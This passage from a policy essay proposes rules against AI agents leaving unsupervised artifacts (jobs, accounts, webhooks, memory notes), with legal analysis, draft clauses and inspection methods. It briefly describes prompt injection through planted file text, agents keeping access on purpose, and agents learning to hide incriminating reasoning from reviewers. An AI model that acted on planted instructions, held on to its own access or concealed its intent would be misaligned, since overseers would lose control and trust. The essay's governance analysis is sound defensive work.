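The motive may also be an outsider's. Suppose an attacker has planted text in one of the files the agent reads on Friday, and the agent follows it and creates a scheduled job the analyst never wanted. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this general kind, in which the user's request is harmless but altered files, memory or tools redirect the agent. The study found that an agent could still appear to complete the user's task, so a correct report on Monday would not rule out an attack.

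The counterfactual test gives an awkward result here. The agent may well have intended the job to run, because it took the planted text for an instruction, but the purpose was the attacker's. Retraining the agent to be tidier would therefore not address the cause. Judging by effect leads to the right immediate decision, because the job is unsupervised whoever wanted it. The company also has to find the planted text, which other agents may have read.

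### Liability without intent

Lawyers have long dealt with organisations that have no single mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) recommend applying two existing legal methods to AI. The law can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It can also hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, whatever they or the program intended. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

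Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to show that the speaker understood the fear the threats would cause. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech in case a court misjudged it. An AI program has no such liberty to protect. Liability could still deter the companies that use agents from useful work, but a standard of reasonable care limits that because it doesn't make them pay for everything their agents leave behind.

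In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that programs' lack of mental states is not a reason to dismiss AI intent. They regard legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, and note that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations. They would sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, while keeping people responsible for it. In practice they disagree less than it seems with Ayres and Balkin, who would also have courts ascribe intentions to programs.

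An objective standard still requires deciding what people should have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that responsibility would be misplaced if developers could excuse a harm as unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way. A company should foresee that an agent with permission to create accounts may leave one behind, even if it does not foresee which account the agent will create or when.

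Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame fits this approach, because it can use the probabilities that someone should have known instead of the ones they believed. They compare an action with a better alternative:

blame = (reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. Suppose that broad permissions create a 30% chance of a forgotten account, while a narrow token removes that risk but costs 10 units more to set up. If N is 100, the company's blame for choosing broad permissions is 0.3 × (100 − 10)/100, or 0.27, regardless of the agent's motive.

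### Effect for the breach, intent for the response

US copyright law suggests a way to combine the two views. As Ayres and Balkin explain, someone can infringe copyright without intending to, but intent affects the damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A rule on persistence could similarly use effect to determine whether there is a breach, and evidence of intent to determine the consequences.

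Any unsupervised artifact that can act would then be a breach, and the company would have to remove it or bring it under supervision. Any further response would depend on the likely cause.

| Likely cause | Further response |
| --- | --- |
| The agent forgot the artifact | Have software check for that type of artifact after each task |
| The agent knew it would remain and left it | Add a stopping condition to the instruction and a limit to the tool |
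| Someone planted an instruction | Remove the text and check other agents that may have read it |
| The agent was trying to keep its access | Suspend the agent, cancel its credentials, preserve the logs and notify the developer |

Considering both intent and effect seems better than relying on either alone, but often nobody will know what caused the persistence. The company can then base its first response on what the artifact can do. Deleting a process that only reads sales figures may be enough, but an unexplained webhook that can start an agent with access to payments justifies suspending the agent until someone investigates.

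The company should also be careful about relying mainly on incriminating statements in agents' reasoning as proof of intent. If developers trained agents to avoid findings of intent, the agents could learn to leave those statements out. Hiding an artifact or repeatedly replacing it after removal is better evidence, because an administrator can check for both in records that the agent can't edit.

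## Applying the tests to the same cases and writing them into a ban

A rule against unsupervised persistence needs wording that an inspector could apply to the analyst's server. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have drafted several restrictions on AI since 2024, but most concern systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown or outperform people at nearly everything. Hardly any would cover a scheduled job that an obedient agent leaves behind.

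### What existing proposals cover

Several of these texts address self-copying. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, says AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. The ban includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The webhook in the sales case comes closest to self-copying because it starts another session of the same agent, but the signatories presumably meant a system that spreads, not a company's own software restarting. The statement doesn't mention what an agent leaves behind after a task. Its ban on "unduly" increasing power might cover the service account, but only if someone decides how much power is undue.

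IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers show national authorities that their systems won't cross the Beijing red lines. The Beijing statement was also a precedent for CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), in which more than 300 prominent people asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The call gives examples of limits without endorsing any. One would prohibit systems that can replicate without human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that people can't immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them. This principle applies the revocability test to a whole AI system, and the nightly job would easily pass.

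According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts who met in London in December 2025 to develop the call warned that once a system can deceive people or "secure its own persistence", the chance to intervene could quickly vanish. But the red lines they discussed for loss of control dealt with self-modification, secret coordination between systems, and access to money and computing infrastructure, and none dealt with artifacts that outlast a task.

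Governments have made little progress towards the deadline. In September 2026, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) welcomed this but still urged governments to open negotiations, and its first demand was a limit on AI that improves itself. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

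The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A cron job isn't a model, so the definition doesn't cover it. It would cover the webhook only if people could no longer control the model that the webhook starts. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with EU law, and enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

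The closest US wording to the completion test comes from a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote its definition of loss of control, which includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this definition could cover the webhook. But the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are, which is very different from ordering a company to delete something.

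Two bills from 2026 concern shutdown and superintelligence:

- The AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's July incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Developers would have to maintain the ability to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Shutting down the model would stop the webhook from restarting the agent, but the nightly job would carry on because it doesn't use a model.
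- The other bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, explain. Common Dreams adds that it would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, but the bill faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

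As these accounts describe them, neither bill covers persistence after a task. Two plans from campaigners, both still proposals, don't cover it in their main aims either. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would commit countries not to develop or deploy it "by any means".

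Keep the Future Human describes a form of automatic expiry, in which a model may do only a licensed amount of computing before it needs new permission. Withholding permission turns the model off. This would eventually stop an unwanted agent, but not an ordinary script that the agent had written.

These texts understandably omit leftover jobs. Stix and colleagues sort loss of control by how much harm it causes and how hard it is to interrupt. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers limited harm that people can contain fairly easily. A forgotten nightly job would barely count as deviation, and legislators who fear human extinction will naturally start with more severe events.

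Preference D1 from Kochar and colleagues, which bars an agent from staying after its task is done, is still the closest thing to a usable clause. But no law yet requires companies to honour it in this form.

### Six artifacts and four tests

The verdicts below apply to the sales case as it stood on Monday morning, assuming the analyst wanted a correct report every night, nobody had mentioned the artifacts, and the administrator could find and remove all of them on request. The note is in the reporting project's memory file.

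| Artifact | Task completion | Principal's awareness | Revocability | Automatic expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly job | Passes: the analyst asked for a nightly report | Fails: nobody told the analyst | Passes: the administrator can delete it | Fails: it has no end date |
| Watching process | Fails: the job rebuilds the report without it | Fails: nobody told the analyst | Passes: the administrator can kill it | Fails: it has no time limit |
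| Service account and key | Passes: the nightly job needs them | Fails: nobody told the analyst | Passes: the administrator can disable them | Fails: the key never expires |
| Webhook | Fails: repairing a future failure is a new task | Fails: nobody told the analyst | Passes: the administrator can delete it | Fails: it has no end date |
| Memory note | Fails: it may prompt checks that nobody requested | Fails: nobody told the analyst | Passes: the administrator can delete it and its copies | Fails: it loads in every later session of the project |
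| Log file | Passes: it can't act | Passes: it can't act | Passes: it can't act | Passes: it can't act |

Within each of the last three columns, every artifact except the log file gets the same verdict, because awareness, revocability and expiry depend on how the agent left its artifacts, and it left them all in much the same way. Only the completion test depends on what each artifact is for. One message on Friday would have changed the whole awareness column, and end dates would have changed the expiry column.

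The nightly job passes half the tests and fails the other half. It does what the analyst wanted, and anyone with the right access can stop it, but nothing will ever prompt the analyst to ask whether the company still needs it. A message and an end date would fix that without interrupting the report.

The service account gets the same four verdicts, but its lack of an end date matters more. The job can do little except rebuild one report, while anyone who obtains the account's key can read the database. If the company deleted the job in three years and forgot the account, the account would then fail the completion test too, but probably nobody would be applying the test. An end date would close the account even if nobody checked it.

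The webhook passes only the revocability test, so a company relying on that test alone would keep the artifact with the widest permissions. If the agent had sent a message and set an end date, the webhook would pass three tests but still fail the completion test. The agent could settle that remaining disagreement by asking the analyst whether they want automatic repairs.

### Ways of combining the tests

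A ban could use a strict rule, which treats an artifact as unsupervised if it fails any of the four tests, or a lenient rule, which requires it to fail all four. In the sales case, the strict rule covers everything except the log file. The lenient rule covers nothing, because the administrator can remove every artifact. A company could therefore comply with the lenient rule indefinitely by employing one administrator who is able to remove its artifacts, even if that person never checks them.

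A graded rule demands more as an artifact's authority and reach grow. One version would work like this:

| Grade | Description | Sales case | Tests it must pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Has no permissions of its own and affects one project | Memory note | Revocability |
| Medium | Can use or grant limited access to one system | Nightly job, watching process, service account | Revocability, awareness and expiry |
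| High | Can start an agent, create credentials, make payments or change several systems | Webhook | All four |

Under this rule, the memory note can stay. The job, the process and the account can stay once the analyst knows about them and they have end dates. The webhook must meet the same conditions, and the analyst must also request it.

To see how the rules trade missed cases against false alarms, suppose that a company finds 200 artifacts left by its agents, 10 of which would eventually cause harm. Of the 200, 120 are low-grade, 60 medium and 20 high, and these groups contain 1, 3 and 6 of the harmful artifacts respectively. Suppose also that the tests give these results (all the figures are invented):

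| Rule | Artifacts caught | Harmful ones caught | Harmful ones missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: fails any test | 150 | 10 | 0 | 140 |
| Graded | 43 | 8 | 2 | 35 |
| Lenient: fails all four | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Whatever the figures, the graded rule catches everything the lenient rule does, because an artifact that fails all four tests must fail revocability, which every grade requires. The strict rule also catches everything the graded rule does, because no grade requires more than the four tests. The size of the gaps between the rules is unknown and would depend on what a company's agents actually leave behind.

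The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful artifact than to investigate a harmless one. The strict rule catches two more harmful artifacts than the graded rule but raises 105 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 52.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The lenient rule raises 32 fewer false alarms than the graded rule but misses six more harmful artifacts, so it is better only if a miss is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the graded rule is best when a miss is as bad as losing between 80 minutes and 13 hours of work.

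Many harmful artifacts would cause more than 13 hours of work, which gives some support to the strict rule, but the two extra artifacts it catches have low or medium grades, so they should do less damage than average. Favouring the strict rule also means assuming that people investigate the 150th artifact as carefully as the first. The rule finds more harmful artifacts than the graded rule only if reviewers with 150 cases recognise them at least 80% as often as reviewers with 43. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the testers' success rate fell by far more than 20% over a long session. Reviewing a list is a different task, but it would be unwise to assume that reviewers stay attentive.

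The strict rule becomes more attractive if software can correct most failures by itself, for example by adding an end date and notifying the owner, because false alarms then cause little trouble. But software can't determine whether the analyst wants automatic repairs, so a person still has to handle most failures of the completion test.

Grading is difficult because someone has to decide where each grade begins. The experts in The Future Society's discussions found it hard to set a non-arbitrary threshold for AI self-improvement, because improvement is continuous. Permissions have clearer boundaries, since an artifact either can create a credential or can't. The setting also matters, and Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether a system works in a high-stakes one, such as critical infrastructure. A job that reads one database might deserve a medium grade at a shop and a high grade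 at a power station.

### A draft clause

A clause based on the graded rule might read:

1. This rule covers anything an AI agent creates or changes that can, after the task, start an action without a person's decision, give access to a system, or enter a model's input automatically.
2. The organisation that deploys the agent is responsible for these artifacts and must assign each one to a role.
3. The organisation must remove each artifact, or register its purpose, permissions, end date and the way to stop it, within 24 hours of the task's outcome becoming final. It must do so within 30 days of the agent stopping in any case. An artifact with no permissions of its own that affects only one project needs no entry if the organisation can remove it.
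4. The principal must know about every registered artifact, and must have asked for any that can start an agent, create credentials, make payments or change several systems.
5. The organisation must prove that it has met these conditions.
6. The rule does not cover a system that its owner has tested and accepted, once the agent's access has ended.
7. An inspector may scan the organisation's systems and have it stop any artifact that the inspector chooses.

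The first item describes what an artifact can do instead of listing types of artifacts. A list would be easier to apply, but it would soon be out of date. For example, a list that named scheduled jobs might miss OpenClaw's heartbeat checklist. The rule does not cover the log file or an ordinary spreadsheet.

*How to Count AIs* argues that before anyone can be accountable for harm, the law must establish which AI caused it, and that this is unusually hard because a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. Making the organisation responsible avoids this problem. The analyst's company would be responsible for the webhook whichever instance had created it. But a consumer who uses an always-on agent at home can't search the provider's servers, so in that case the provider should be responsible for whatever remains on its own systems, and should give the user a list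 of anything the agent left elsewhere.

The time allowed for cleanup starts when the outcome is final, because removing everything when the agent stops could cancel work in progress. The 30-day limit is for outcomes that never arrive. Twenty-four hours may be too long for an artifact that can make payments, so a regulator could set a shorter limit for the high grade. Five minutes would probably be too short, since some deleted Google API keys kept working for 23 minutes.

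The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems won't cross its red lines. No organisation could meet that standard for everything its agents leave behind, because no general method can establish what every script will do. But an organisation can prove that an artifact has an owner, limited permissions and an end date. An artifact missing from the register would count as a breach unless the organisation showed that no agent had made it or that it didn't need an entry.

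The principal's agreement is harder to prove. Kochar and colleagues would require evidence that a person understood the important terms, and would not let an agent express preferences on the person's behalf, so an agent couldn't approve its own register entries. One of their prototypes shows what better evidence might look like. A user lets a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds an email tool and a program that tracks the user's behaviour. The software checks each tool against a dated version of what the user accepted, and keeps both additions off until the user approves them. A similar record could show that the analyst had agreed to a nightly job but not to a webhook.

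The exemption in item 6 applies to finished products such as the bicycle shop's booking site. It shouldn't cover an unrequested program the agent hides inside the product, or a system the agent can still change.

### What an inspector would do

Since the register may be incomplete, an inspector would start by scanning the organisation's systems and comparing the results with the register and the agent's logs. The inspector would then run a revocation drill on a few registered artifacts, try a credential past its end date, and talk briefly with the principal to check whether they had understood the notice.

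Checking a random sample is enough to find common failures. If 10% of the covered artifacts that the scan finds are missing from the register, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 3% are missing, the chance falls to 60%, and the inspector would need to check about 100 artifacts for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking every high-grade artifact would be safer.

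The inspector also has to be independent. In their statement, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complain that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on self-improving AI. They would let auditors decide what to test and publish their findings. Inspectors looking for leftover artifacts need the same freedom, because a company that chose which servers to scan could leave out the ones that still held artifacts.

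### Ordinary automation

Critics can object that any such rule would catch ordinary automation. Companies already depend on scheduled jobs, service accounts and webhooks that few people look at. Nobody would call the nightly job a loss of supervision if an engineer had written it, so regulating the same job because an agent wrote it seems arbitrary. Engineers also use agents to write much of their code, so a rule about agents could cover most new software.

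The objection is decisive against some broad bans. PauseAI's *4 levels of AI regulation* gives a ban on software such as AutoGPT, which runs autonomous agents, as an example of regulating how people use AI. Such a ban would stop both the 2 a.m. bug fix and the forgotten webhook.

It would be better to exempt code that a person has adopted than code that a person wrote. *A Narrow Path* spares human-written code in its condition that AIs should not improve other AIs, but that distinction doesn't help much here, because the agent's cron job is ordinary code that a person could have written. If an engineer reads the agent's script, puts it into the company's software and takes responsibility for it, the script becomes the engineer's work. Clicking "approve" shouldn't be enough, because people approve things so readily.

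The draft clause also allows automation, provided each job has a register entry and an end date. The agent's tool layer can write the entry. The main burden is renewal. A company with 500 registered jobs on 90-day terms would have to make about 2,000 renewal decisions a year. At five minutes each, these would take roughly 170 hours, shared among all the jobs' owners. That is a real burden, but a small one for a company that relies on 500 jobs.

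A forgotten job is no safer when a human wrote it, as critics rightly point out. NIST's rule on temporary accounts already applies regardless of who created them, and a company might sensibly keep one register for human-created and agent-created jobs. The argument for starting with agents is that they can create artifacts much faster than people do, and there may be no colleague who remembers why an artifact exists.

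The clause would change little for automation that somebody wants, such as the 2 a.m. bug fix. That job starts an agent, so it needs to pass all four tests. The customer ordered it, knows what it does and can switch it off. To comply, the company would have to register the job and give it an end date.
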